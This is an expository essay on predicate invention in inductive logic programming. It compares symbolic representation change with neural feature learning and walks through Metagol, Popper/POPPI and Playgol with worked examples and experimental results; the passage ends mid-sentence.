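# Learning new symbolic representations, as deep networks learn features

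## What it means to change a representation

In machine learning, a representation is the vocabulary used to describe data to a learner. For a photograph it may be a grid of pixel values, and for a family it may be a list of facts about who is whose mother. The choice matters because a task that is hopeless in one vocabulary can be easy in another. Deep neural networks owe much of their success to feature learning, in which each layer learns during training to re-describe the output of the layer below in a way that makes the task easier. Systems that reason with explicit symbols, such as logical facts and if-then rules, mostly don't do this. A person writes their vocabulary in advance, and the systems can learn only what it can express. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to let such systems extend the vocabulary themselves, which is called predicate invention.

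In *From Statistical Relational to Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, De Raedt, Dumančić and colleagues (2020) surveyed neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The last open problem they listed was "symbolic representation learning". They wrote that deep learning is effective because it can change the representation of the data until the target task becomes easier, and that the same ability at the symbolic level would make neurosymbolic systems much more capable. They called this "a major open challenge" that ideas from neural networks might help with.

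Four years later the same four people published a longer version of the survey, *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2024). It still contains the paragraph, with a few words moved, and cites the same two papers as leads. One is Andrew Cropper's *Playgol* (2019), in which a learner sets itself practice tasks and keeps the reusable pieces of its solutions. The other is a 2019 paper on auto-encoding logic programs, which compress facts into invented predicates and then rebuild the facts from those predicates.

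An unchanged paragraph is weak evidence that nothing had changed, since authors reuse text and the journal had had the longer version since 2021. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar assessment. It treats predicate invention as a central problem of automated science, and describes the claim that language models solve it as "a research programme rather than a completed result".

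### Four points and a line

The smallest useful example of a changed representation has four data points. XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and is true when exactly one of them is 1. A perceptron, which is a single artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Geometrically it draws a line across the plane and puts one class on each side. That is enough for AND and for OR, as Yang (2025), in *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks*, shows in teaching slides from Georgetown University. It is not enough for XOR. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. The four points then impose four requirements:

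- (0,0) must give 0, so b ≤ 0
- (1,0) must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0
- (0,1) must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0
- (1,1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is not positive, −b is at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive, which contradicts the last line. *Chapter 8*, from lecture notes at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, describes XOR as the simplest Boolean function that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute.

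We can add two more neurons, called hidden units, between the inputs and the output. The first, h₁, is 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0, so it computes OR. The second, h₂, is 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0, so it computes AND.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ (OR) | h₂ (AND) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the new coordinates, both positive points are at (1,0), and the test h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 > 0 separates them from the other two points. The output neuron can still draw only one line, but it now receives a different description of the data. *Chapter 11* of the Poznań notes presents this change of representation as the principle underlying all of deep learning.

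The hidden units contain slightly less information than the inputs, because they no longer distinguish (0,1) from (1,0). I picked the numbers by hand, so the construction shows only that a good representation exists, not how to learn one. Yang's slides make the same distinction when they say that one hidden layer can "represent (not learn)" an approximation of any function. Training replaces the sharp thresholds with smooth curves and then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

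### An invented parent

Symbolic learners work with predicates and clauses. A predicate is a symbol for a property or relation that is true or false of given objects. For example, mother(ann, bob) means that Ann is Bob's mother. A clause is an if-then rule with one conclusion, called the head, and a list of conditions, called the body. A literal is a predicate with its arguments, possibly negated, and a program's size is usually measured by its number of literals.

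Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that learns sets of clauses. The learner starts with positive and negative examples and background knowledge B, the predicates and facts it has before the task begins. It looks for a set of clauses H such that B and H together imply every positive example and none of the negative ones. (With noisy data, most systems try to imply as many positives and as few negatives as they can.) A learner's hypothesis space is the set of all programs it could output under its restrictions. *Turning 30*, a survey of the field (Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton, 2020), compares background knowledge to the features of ordinary machine learning. By that comparison, the traditional practice of having experts write background knowledge by hand is feature engineering, which deep learning made unnecessary in image recognition.

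*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) illustrates the alternative with the classic task of learning "grandparent" when the background knowledge contains only "mother" and "father". In the notation below, ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters are variables.

```
grandparent(X,Z) :- mother(X,Y), mother(Y,Z).
grandparent(X,Z) :- mother(X,Y), father(Y,Z).
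grandparent(X,Z) :- father(X,Y), mother(Y,Z).
grandparent(X,Z) :- father(X,Y), father(Y,Z).
```

This is correct, and takes four clauses and 12 literals. A learner that can introduce a symbol of its own has a shorter option:

```
grandparent(X,Z) :- inv(X,Y), inv(Y,Z).
inv(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
```

That program has three clauses and seven literals. A human reader can see that "inv" means "parent", though nothing in the program depends on the name. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2021) gives the general definition. If ps(P) is the set of predicate symbols in a program P, then a hypothesis H contains an invented predicate when ps(H) has a member that is not in ps(B ∪ E⁺ ∪ E⁻), where E⁺ and E⁻ are the positive and negative examples.

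The saving here is only five literals, but it grows quickly. Defining great-grandparents in the old vocabulary takes eight clauses, one for each sequence of mothers and fathers, and 32 literals in total. With "inv" it takes three clauses and 8 literals.

The shorter program can also generalise better, as the grandparent case shows. Suppose that a learner prefers short programs and that its positive examples include no father's father. After seeing two kinds of grandparent, it will write two flat clauses, with 6 literals in total. A third kind brings the flat program to 9 literals. The version with the invented predicate has only 7, so it is now the shortest that fits, provided that the negative examples rule out looser rules. It also covers the father's father, although the learner saw no example of one.

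Shortening a program through invention does not guarantee that it will generalise better. Cropper and Dumančić repeat a warning from the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos that the rule that the simpler of two hypotheses with equal training error will do better on new data, taken literally, has been shown false by both proof and experiment. Invention helps here because parenthood really is a common factor in the four cases. A spurious common factor would shorten a program in the same way, but the program would generalise badly.

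### Stacking one invention on another

Larger gains come when invented predicates appear in the definitions of other invented predicates. Let tail(A,B) hold when B is the list A without its first element. Cropper and Morel show a two-clause program that drops the first four elements of a list:

```
f(A,B) :- inv(A,C), inv(C,B).
inv(A,B) :- tail(A,C), tail(C,B).
```

The invented predicate drops two elements, and f applies it twice, so f drops four. A predicate that calls f twice drops eight, the next drops sixteen, and a chain of ten such clauses drops 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each clause has a head and two conditions, so the whole program has 30 literals. The same program written in the original vocabulary, without recursion, is one clause with 1,024 conditions.

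At this size, most of the reduction in program length comes from inventing a single predicate, rather than from stacking several. If a learner may invent only one, its best plan is a predicate that drops 32 elements and a main clause that calls it 32 times, for 66 literals in total. Stacking matters more as the number of elements grows. For 2²⁰ elements, a little over a million, a program with one invention needs 2,050 literals and a full stack needs 60. The flat program grows in proportion to the number of elements, the program with one invention in proportion to its square root, and the stack in proportion to its logarithm. The stack is only slightly less efficient when the number of elements is not a power of two. Dropping 1,000 elements takes 34 literals, with nine doubling clauses and a final clause that combines six of the ten available predicates.

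Deleting a thousand list elements is an artificial task, and a recursive program with a counter would do it more elegantly. Games offer a more natural example. Cropper and Dumančić describe a benchmark in which a learner must recover the rules of games such as Connect Four from records of play. The reference rules define a win in terms of lines, and lines in terms of columns, rows and diagonals. These auxiliary concepts are not strictly necessary, but they sometimes make the solution several orders of magnitude smaller. At the time of their survey, no predicate invention method was strong enough to do well on the benchmark.

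### What substitution takes away

Invented symbols are "not strictly necessary" in many problems besides Connect Four. Replacing each "inv" in the three-clause grandparent program with its definitions gives four clauses, because the symbol occurs twice in the main clause and has two definitions. A learner without invention would write the same four clauses. Logic programmers call this operation unfolding. In programs without negation, it can always remove a non-recursive predicate whose definition uses only old symbols. Unfolding the ten-clause stack gives back the clause with 1,024 conditions.

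Such a predicate therefore adds no expressive power, because the old vocabulary could already define, at greater length, any relation that the enlarged one can. A predicate that calls itself can add expressive power, because replacing it with its definition never eliminates it. Cropper and Dumančić illustrate this with reachability in a graph. Without recursion, a program needs a separate clause for every path length, and no finite number of clauses covers them all.

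The remaining benefits of the substitutable kind are a smaller search and fewer examples. A crude count of the search space ignores variables and considers only which predicate goes into each slot of a program. The flat grandparent program has 12 slots and three available symbols, which makes 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. The program with an invented symbol has 7 slots and four symbols, which makes 4⁷ = 16,384. Invention increases the base but reduces the exponent. Cropper and Morel give the same reason for invention, that the amount of search in ILP often depends on the size of the smallest solution.

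Adding a symbol can also slow the search. If a 7-literal solution had existed in the old vocabulary, the learner would have faced 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and the extra symbol would have made its search about seven times longer without any benefit.

One objection to the first figure is that many older systems never search for 12 literals at once. Aleph, one of the most popular, picks a positive example, finds a good clause for it, removes the examples that clause explains, and repeats. Aleph can therefore learn the flat program in four easy searches. But this method needs an example of every kind of grandparent. It also has no natural place for invention, because a clause that defines "inv" explains no example until another clause uses it. A learner has to judge the two clauses together, which is one reason early systems such as Aleph did not support invention.

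Whether invention is necessary or just convenient also depends on which limits we hold fixed. Cropper and Morel call it *necessary* when the hypothesis space contains no solution without an invented symbol, and *useful* when the optimal solution has one. Their experiments allow at most five conditions per clause, so no single clause can drop six elements, and a predicate that could in principle be eliminated becomes necessary in practice. Similarly, we can write XOR directly in terms of x₁ and x₂ by nesting the three threshold formulas above, so the hidden units are "substitutable" too. They are necessary only because the output neuron can only separate its inputs with a line.

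All this concerns predicates defined from other predicates. The picture changes when a predicate has a grounding, a link between the symbol and the raw data that it describes. Marra and colleagues give a well-known example in which the input is a pair of images of handwritten digits and the label is their sum:

```
addition(X1,X2,Z) :- digit(X1,Y1), digit(X2,Y2), Z is Y1+Y2.
```

Here digit(X1,Y1) means that image X1 shows the number Y1, and a neural network decides when that holds. No unfolding can remove "digit", because the program has no other symbols for what an image contains. The predicate brings information into the symbolic part of the system that was not there before. (A person chose this symbol and wrote the rule. The network learned only what the symbol refers to, from the sums alone.)

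Some recent systems for robots also invent the grounded symbols. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) discusses one system whose invented predicates are trained networks and another whose predicates are short Python programs that query a vision-language model. The extra information makes the predicates less clear. Anyone can read the two clauses that define "inv", but the physical meaning of a predicate made of network weights is hard to interpret, as its makers acknowledge.

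### Where the comparison with feature learning holds

Cropper and Dumančić compare predicate invention with feature learning and find that they share the central goal of improving learning by changing the representation of the problem. The examples above suggest two more similarities. In both fields, a new description can turn a hard task into an easy one even when it is just a function of the old description. Descriptions also help most when they build on each other, as layers do in a deep network and as the doubling clauses do in the list program.

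Yet the two lines of research have had little contact, according to the survey, mainly because they operate on different principles. Small changes to a hidden unit's weights produce small changes in its output, so the training procedure can use the error to determine which way to move each weight. Predicates and clauses are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually, so the learner has to try candidates and test them.

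TILDE, a decision-tree learner that Cropper and Dumančić describe, can miss a rule even when it doesn't have to invent a predicate. Suppose the right rule is to repair a machine when a worn part has more than three components. TILDE adds conditions one at a time and keeps those that help to separate the classes. The condition "the part has Y components" separates nothing, because it is true of every part. It becomes useful only together with "Y is greater than 3", so TILDE rejects it and never reaches the rule unless a user has set it to look ahead. Inventing a predicate is a harder case of the same problem, because the learner has to guess both a definition and a use for the predicate before any score improves.

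This probably explains why networks have many more features than symbolic learners have invented symbols. A network layer can have thousands of features, many of them useless, because training can give the useless ones a small weight. For a symbolic learner, each extra predicate is another candidate for every slot in every program. Cropper and colleagues report that too much irrelevant background knowledge harms learning, to the point that one system, Forgetgol, deletes some of what it has learned. Invented vocabularies therefore tend to hold only a handful of symbols, each useful enough to keep.

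Some of the differences favour symbols. A predicate with variables applies to objects and lists that the learner has never seen, while the usual way of feeding relations to a network is to flatten them into a table. Cropper and Dumančić point out that a table needs n³ features to hold the addition relation on n numbers, a million for n = 100, while a logic program needs one line. A table cannot hold infinite relations. They also note that attempts to make neural networks produce symbolic constructs had sacrificed expressiveness and could learn only short programs in a restricted logic.

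An invented predicate is also an explicit object that a program can store, print and reuse in another task. Features in a network are rarely this explicit. *From Found to Designed* (2026) observes that the concepts in large language models arise from distributed statistical learning, so researchers mostly discover them after training and cannot point to them as parts of the architecture. Explicitness is an advantage, but it does not make a symbol called "inv" meaningful. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists the lack of clear interpretations among the traditional weaknesses of invented predicates.

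### Four questions for every attempt

Without a gradient, each system must make decisions that a neural network never has to make separately. Cropper and Dumančić take a list of these decisions from Stefan Kramer, who asked in 1995 when a learner should invent a symbol, how it should invent one (for instance, with how many arguments), and how it should judge the result. His questions, slightly changed, apply to each of the attempts that follow.

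A new symbol may come from a template that a person supplied, an exhaustive search, a repeated pattern in old solutions, a neural network or a language model. The source usually shows how much of the invention the designers had already done by hand. For example, if a system needs to know in advance that the new symbol "inv" relates two people, its designers have already supplied a good part of the concept "parent".

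Program size is the usual measure of a new representation, and the grandparent example shows why it works and what it assumes. Other candidates are accuracy on the task and the ability to reconstruct the data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* sets a higher standard for science, where a new concept should compress observations, support correct predictions, contribute to explanations and hold up in experiments. Logical verification alone cannot show that a concept meets this standard, because a predicate may be consistent with its premises and correspond to nothing in nature.

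It matters whether the symbols build on one another and whether they help on other tasks. A system that invents only one layer of predicates gets the 66-literal program and never the 30-literal one, and a symbol that shortens one program may be only a convenient abbreviation for that program. Cropper and Dumančić describe a 2014 experiment that bears on both points. Dianhuan Lin and colleagues gave a learner 17 string-editing tasks and let it keep every solution, including invented predicates, as background knowledge for the rest. Its program for task 3 called its program for task 12, which called the one for task 17, which called the one for task 15. The same learner could not solve three of the tasks when it had to start each one from scratch.

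## Inventing predicates while learning one task: Metagol and POPPI

The learner in Lin's string-editing experiment could build its vocabulary over 17 tasks. In the oldest research on predicate invention, learners tried to invent predicates within a single task, where the only evidence for a new predicate is that it helps explain examples of a different predicate.

In 1988 Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine proposed inverse resolution, which Cropper and Dumančić count among the earliest approaches to invention. Resolution is a basic step of logical proof that combines two clauses by cancelling a condition of one against the head of the other. Inverse resolution runs the step backwards. Suppose a learner has two clauses about who may enter a building:

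```
entry(X) :- adult(X), ticket(X).
entry(X) :- adult(X), guest(X).
```

It looks for clauses that would have produced these two by resolution, and finds:

```
entry(X) :- adult(X), inv(X).
inv(X) :- ticket(X).
inv(X) :- guest(X).
```

Resolving the first clause with either of the others gives back one of the originals, and "inv" disappears. Since resolution erases the symbol it cancels, a learner working backwards can make one up. But the same pair of clauses has many other possible ancestors. Cropper and Morel write that these methods were never shown to be complete (guaranteed to find a solution if there is one), partly because nothing defined the hypothesis space.

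They also repeat Kramer's 1995 questions about when and how to invent a symbol, including what types its arguments should have. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) still describes inventing useful predicates as "not a trivial task".

### Metagol's templates

Cropper and Morel credit a system called Metagol, from the mid-2010s, with reviving interest in the problem. Metagol builds a program as a by-product of proving the examples. Its user supplies metarules, which are clause templates with variables in place of the predicates. The best known is the chain:

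```
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).
```

To prove an example, Metagol first tries the background knowledge and any clauses it has already adopted. If those fail, it matches the example with the head of a template, fills Q and R with available symbols, keeps the resulting clause, and then tries to prove the two conditions in the same way. When a choice fails, it backtracks. It begins with programs of one clause, and each time the search fails, it allows one more clause and one more new symbol.

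Suppose a robot can only step right, and the example is a move from square 0 to square 4. With one clause, Metagol can write f(A,B) :- right(A,C), right(C,B), which stops at square 2. If allowed two clauses, it can also use a new symbol, f1. It fills Q with f1 and must then prove that f1 leads from square 0 to some other square. No background fact mentions f1, so Metagol applies the chain again, adds the clause f1(A,B) :- right(A,C), right(C,B), and reaches square 2. It reuses f1 for R, which takes the robot to square 4. Metagol invents this double step without any hint that it would be useful, because a clause with two conditions can't cover four single steps.

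This works only if the user supplies the right templates. In the grandparent program, each definition of "inv" has a single condition, which requires a template of the form P(A,B) :- Q(A,B). A user who supplies only the chain template will get the four flat clauses, all of which are chains, and Metagol will never invent the concept of a parent. On other tasks, Metagol finds no solution without the right templates. The usual templates cover relations with one or two arguments, so Metagol has difficulty with any rule that needs a three-argument relation, such as the relation that joins an element and a list into a longer list. Cropper and Morel add that for some problems nobody can provide adequate templates.

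Other systems required information from the user that was even closer to the answer. They had placeholders for "invented" symbols, and the user had to specify how many arguments each placeholder took and their types. Cropper and Morel remark that this "rather defeats the point".

### Popper and learning from failures

*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduced Popper, a learner that needs no templates. The user declares which predicates may appear in the heads and bodies of clauses. Popper then repeatedly generates a program, tests it on the examples, and turns each failure into constraints on what it may generate next.

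In their example, Popper searches eight programs for one that finds the last element of a list. The positive examples are that "laura" ends in a and "penelope" in e. The negative examples are that "emma" ends in m and "james" in e. Popper first tries a program that returns the first element. This implies neither positive example, so it is too specific. Adding conditions can only make it more specific, so Popper discards the two programs that do that. Next it tries the second element, which is correct for "laura" and "penelope" but also gives m for "emma". That program is too general, and adding clauses can't help, so Popper discards the two programs that add them. The third program it tries reverses the list and returns the first element. This fits all the examples, and Popper has ruled out four of the eight programs without running them.

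The generating stage uses an answer set solver, a program that takes logical rules and constraints and finds sets of facts that satisfy them all. Each set describes one candidate program. Popper tries programs of a given size and increases the size only when none are left, so the first solution it finds has the fewest literals possible. The Popper paper compares five systems and lists this first version as "No" for predicate invention.

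### Invention as a choice for the solver

POPPI, from 2021, is Popper with invention added. It describes the clause f(A,B) :- inv1(A,C), right(C,B) to the solver with three facts:

```
h_lit(0,f,2,(0,1))
b_lit(0,inv1,2,(0,2))
b_lit(0,right,2,(2,1))
```

The first fact describes the head and the others describe the body. The numbers in each fact are the clause's index, the predicate's number of arguments, and the variables, with 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. One additional rule makes "inv1" available:

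```
{invented(inv1,1..A)} :- max_arity(A).
```

The curly brackets let the solver either include the symbol "inv1", with any number of arguments from one to a maximum of A, or leave it out. The solver therefore settles most of Kramer's questions during its ordinary search. POPPI invents a symbol when the smallest program that fits the examples contains one, and it infers the argument types from how the program uses them.

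Further constraints remove useless variants. An invented symbol must appear in at least one clause head and at least one clause body. A program may use "inv2" only if it also uses "inv1", and the definition of "inv1" may call "inv2", but the definition of "inv2" may not call "inv1". Invented predicates can still build on each other, since f can call "inv1", which can call "inv2".

POPPI also needed a new way to learn from failure. When a program implies no positive example, Popper can rule out any larger program that contains it, provided the larger program's clauses do not call one another. This does not help with invention, because an invented predicate is always called by another clause. Cropper and Morel therefore replaced this rule with *redundancy constraints*. Suppose that f calls "inv1" twice, that "inv1" drops two elements from a list, and that the whole program implies no positive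 example. Adding a clause that defines f by reversing the list might produce a solution, but the definition of "inv1" would contribute nothing to it. POPPI rules out this larger program because a smaller solution would omit that definition.

Cropper and Morel give a proof that these constraints never remove an optimal program. The proof seems to have a gap when one clause calls an invented predicate twice and the two calls need different definitions. For example, when the grandparent program is learned from data without a father's father, a five-literal version in which "inv" covers only fathers implies no positive example. The resulting constraint, as the paper's appendix defines it, excludes every program that keeps this version's two clauses and adds non-recursive definitions of "inv", including the correct seven-literal program. The problem goes away if the data include a father's father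 and a mother's mother, but one benefit of having the symbol was generalising to combinations missing from the examples.

### When invention is necessary or useful

Whether invention is necessary or useful, in Cropper and Morel's sense, depends on the size of the task and the settings. They measure a solution's size in literals, so invention is useful when it allows a smaller solution than is possible without it. (Their printed formula compares the solution that has the invented symbol with all solutions, itself included, which can't be what they meant.) For the robot, moving four steps to the right takes one clause with five literals. The smallest program with an invented symbol has six, so invention is neither necessary nor useful. For eight steps, the single clause has nine literals, while a program that invents a four-step move and uses it twice has eight. Invention is therefore useful,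 and if a clause may have at most five conditions, it is also necessary.

### Two tasks built to benefit

Cropper and Morel observed that few earlier papers had evaluated predicate invention experimentally, and none systematically. They ran three experiments, the first two on problems "purposely designed to benefit" from it. POPPI and Popper could use at most three clauses, each with at most six variables and five conditions.

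In the first experiment, a robot in a 100 by 100 grid had to learn to move right exactly k times, for k = 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. The only background knowledge was the predicate "right". Each run had ten positive examples and k − 1 negative ones, in which the robot moved too few steps. The researchers repeated every run five times with a two-minute limit.

POPPI did far better than Popper. For 16 steps, it could learn a program of two clauses and ten literals. In this program, "inv1" chains four single steps, and f calls "inv1" four times.

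The settings largely guaranteed that Popper would lose. With at most five conditions in a clause and no invented symbols, it can express four steps but not eight, and it quickly reports that the longer tasks have no solution. Cropper and Morel recorded the maximum learning time for those cases. But they explain in a footnote that Popper also failed to find a solution in time when allowed 24 conditions, so the settings probably didn't change the outcome.

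Metagol was the best system when its templates did not include recursion. For 16 steps it learned four chain clauses, each covering twice as many steps as the one below it. A version of Metagol that could not reuse its invented predicates needed k − 1 clauses for k steps and performed badly, which suggests that the gain comes from reusing invented predicates rather than just having them. With one recursive template added, Metagol also performed badly because its search is inefficient, while POPPI still performed well.

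In the second experiment, the task was to find the kth element of a list, for k from 2 to 14. The lists were random orderings of the 26 lowercase letters, and the background knowledge was "head" and "tail". Each run had one positive example, with every other letter of the list as a negative example. The results were much the same as in the first experiment. Both tasks repeat one operation a fixed number of times, so the second adds little evidence that POPPI would find useful predicates in less regular problems.

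### The price when nothing needs inventing

The third experiment used ten list-processing puzzles from the Popper paper that should not benefit from invention. Each puzzle had ten positive and ten negative examples, made from random lists of up to 50 numbers. The researchers tested the learned programs on 2,000 new examples, half of them negative, so a program that rejects everything scores 50%.

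| Puzzle | POPPI, seconds | Popper, seconds | Metagol, seconds | Metagol, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| addhead | 1 | 0.4 | 120 | 50% |
| dropk | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| droplast | 5 | 4 | 120 | 50% |
| evens | 8 | 6 | 120 | 50% |
| finddup | 91 | 48 | 120 | 50% |
| last | 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 100% |
| len | 25 | 16 | 120 | 50% |
| member | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 100% |
| sorted | 32 | 35 | 120 | 50% |
| threesame | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 99% |

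POPPI and Popper both scored at least 98% on every puzzle. Over all ten puzzles, POPPI took about 168 seconds and Popper 114, so the ability to invent predicates made learning take roughly 50% longer. Cropper and Morel conclude that invention is "not too costly" when it is unnecessary. They also write that Popper was faster in all cases but never by as much as a factor of two, but their figures show that POPPI was slightly faster on "sorted" and took more than three times as long on "member", where both times were under a second.

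According to the appendix, the puzzles allowed only two clauses, which leaves room for one invented symbol. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much two or five unnecessary symbols would hurt performance.

Metagol did no better than chance on seven of the ten puzzles. Cropper and Morel also ran POPPI with Metagol's templates as extra constraints, and it fell to 50% on eight puzzles that it had solved almost perfectly without them. The templates clearly cause part of Metagol's difficulty, but they can't cause all of it, since Metagol solved "last" and "threesame" with the same templates and the restricted POPPI did not. The clause limit may be one reason, because template clauses are short and a program needs more of them.

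### Two symbols at a time

When the user allows n clauses, POPPI makes n − 1 invented symbols available, because the target needs at least one clause and so does each new symbol. Programs often use fewer. The grandparent program, for example, has three clauses but only one invented symbol, "parent", because defining "parent" takes two clauses.

On the robot task, one clause with five conditions covers five steps. Two clauses cover up to 25, and three cover up to 125, if each calls the next five times. A fourth clause would raise the limit to 625 but enlarge the search, even with "right" as the only background predicate. If we count only the largest programs, with five conditions in every clause, and ignore variables and recursion, there are 3⁵ × 2⁵ = 7,776 three-clause programs, because each condition of "f" can be "right", "inv1" or "inv2", each condition of "inv1" can be "right" or "inv2",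 and "inv2" can call only "right". With a fourth clause and a third invented symbol, there are 4⁵ × 3⁵ × 2⁵, or about eight million.

Many of these programs do the same thing but are written differently. In an example from Cropper and Morel, POPPI is learning to move right eight times. It tries a two-step "inv1" followed by two single steps, which fails because it moves only four squares. POPPI then tries a single step, "inv1" and another single step, which also moves four squares. It misses the equivalence because its constraints compare programs by their form, and it doesn't unfold the invented symbol. Cropper and Morel proposed reasoning about unfolded programs as future work.

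### Popper since POPPI

*Learning programs by combining programs* (Cropper, 2022) adds a fourth stage to Popper. The learner finds fragments of a program separately and then searches for the best combination, which makes large programs much easier to learn when their clauses are independent. The abstract lists invention among the features the method supports, but invention probably benefits least, because the learner still has to find, as one fragment, both the clauses that define "inv" and the clause that calls it.

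Cerna and Cropper (2024), in *Generalisation through Negation and Predicate Invention*, extended what an invented symbol can express. Their example is from Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule about structures of coloured pieces. The rule "all the cones are red" is out of reach for most ILP systems, because the variables in a clause's conditions can only mean "there is some object such that". Cerna and Cropper's system, NOPI, learns a program equivalent to this one, which uses a double negation:

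```
all_red(A) :- scene(A), not inv(A).
inv(A) :- cone(A,B), not red(B).
```

The invented predicate "inv" holds when some cone is not red, and "all_red" holds when "inv" does not. Unfolding can't remove "inv" the way it removed "parent", because the negation applies to the whole statement that some cone is not red. Invention therefore adds expressive power here, even without recursion. Cerna and Cropper report much better accuracy and learning times on several sets of problems.

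More recent work on Popper has focused on speed. *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming* (Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo, 2025) stops the solver from generating many of the rules that differ only in their variable names. In tests on 449 tasks, learning became significantly faster on 128 and slower on 12. On one hard task, the time spent generating programs fell from over an hour to 17 seconds. The method in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2025) uses the background knowledge before learning starts to discard rules that cannot be part of an optimal program, such as a rule that requires a number to be both odd and even. This shortened learning on 178 of 419 tasks, by 20 minutes on average.

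The experiments in both papers measure how long Popper takes with and without the new method, and are not designed to test predicate invention. The solver encoding in the symmetry paper has no invented symbols. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna point out that systems with predicate invention could use their preprocessing, but it would help less there because it derives constraints from facts in the background knowledge, and a predicate that has not been invented yet has no facts.

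The April 2026 version of the README for logic-and-learning-lab's *Popper* (2021) explains how to turn on predicate invention and shows Popper inventing "parent" in the grandparent task. It also warns that invention is "currently *very* expensive" and advises users to avoid it if possible. An unofficial mirror has what appears to be a newer version, which lacks the section on invention but keeps the advice. Searching without invention has become much faster since 2021, but there is little sign that the practical limit on invented symbols has moved.

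Some recent projects work around the limit by having people choose the intermediate concepts. For example, *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* uses Popper in robotics to learn an ordered sequence of small, reusable rules instead of searching for one large program.

*Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (Magiera, Wiebel-Herboth and Jäkel, 2026) describes a learner that starts with no knowledge and a fixed set of clause forms. Every rule has two conditions and at most three distinct variables, and each condition can call any known predicate or the one the machine is learning. There are 3⁴ = 81 ways to place the variables, so with 20 known predicates the machine has at most 81 × 21² = 35,721 rules to consider for each new concept.

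The machine learns addition, subtraction, multiplication and division without templates chosen for the task or a special form for recursion. But a teacher modelled the sequence of concepts on a primary school curriculum and supplied examples for each one. Before addition, the machine learns "transfer_one", which takes one unit from the second number of a pair and adds it to the first, so that (two, three) becomes (three, two). Addition then means repeating this until the second number is zero. POPPI would have to invent an intermediate predicate like "transfer_one", whereas here the teacher decided that the machine should learn it, and when. *ADVENT* (2026) instead uses a language model to propose new predicates.

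## Learning from self-made tasks: Playgol

Magiera and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-made curriculum moves much of the hard work from the learner to the teacher. Andrew Cropper's *Playgol* describes a system that learns without a teacher by making up random practice tasks, solving the ones it can, and keeping the solutions as new predicates to use on the user's tasks. Cropper compares this to a child playing with Lego. A child who has never seen the bricks would probably struggle to build a house with a pitched roof on request, but might learn what makes a wall stable by first building animals and ships.

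### Playing and building

The user gives Playgol background knowledge, clause templates, a set of "build" tasks, the number of practice tasks to attempt and a maximum program size. Playgol starts with the practice, or "play", tasks, which it draws at random from the set of all possible examples. In one of Cropper's two test domains, a robot can carry a ball around a grid. Each example is a pair of states, one with the starting positions of the robot and ball and the other with their goal positions. The task is to find a program that turns the first state into the second.

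To solve the play tasks, Playgol calls Metagol, the template-based learner that invents predicates while it proves an example. Playgol first allows programs of one clause and tries every task, saving each solution as a background predicate. Then it allows two clauses and returns to the unsolved tasks with the saved predicates available. It keeps raising the limit in this way, up to five clauses in the experiments.

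*Bias reformulation for one-shot function induction* (Lin, Dechter and colleagues, 2014) had introduced this procedure as "dependent learning" for its 17 string-editing tasks. The learner first solves the tasks that need few clauses and can then reuse their solutions in harder ones, so nobody has to rank the tasks by difficulty. For example, with the predicates saved from task 12, task 3 needed one clause instead of five.

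Playgol also saves the predicates that Metagol invents while solving a task. If Playgol discovered merge sort during play, and Metagol had invented one predicate to split a list and another to merge two lists, Playgol would add all three to the background knowledge.

In the second stage, Playgol attempts the user's tasks, called build tasks, with the enlarged vocabulary. It doesn't carry solutions from one build task to the next, so any improvement over plain Metagol must come from play. The main difference from the work of Lin and colleagues is that their learner practised on tasks people had chosen. They had collected 30 problems and kept the 17 they judged learnable with the operations they supplied.

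### What a new predicate costs

Saved predicates involve the same trade-off as the invented "parent", between shorter programs and a larger choice of symbols. To make it exact, suppose a learner has p predicate symbols and m metarules (Metagol's clause templates), each with at most j conditions. To write a clause, it picks a metarule and then a symbol for the head and for each condition, which gives at most m·p^(j+1) clauses. A program of n clauses requires n such choices, so the number of programs is at most

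(m·p^(j+1))^n

The formula is an upper limit because it counts programs with the same clauses in a different order as separate programs. Play increases p but is meant to reduce n.

The number of programs also affects how many examples a learner needs. Take a bad program, one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new cases. The chance that it gets s random examples right is at most (1 − ε)^s, which is less than e^(−εs). If there are N programs in total, the chance that any bad one survives all the examples is at most N·e^(−εs). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough that s ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)). With the count above in place of N, this becomes

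s ≥ (1/ε)(n ln m + (j+1) n ln p + ln(1/δ))

Now suppose that play adds c predicates and that, thanks to them, the target program needs k fewer clauses. The theorem in *Playgol* states that the required number of examples falls when

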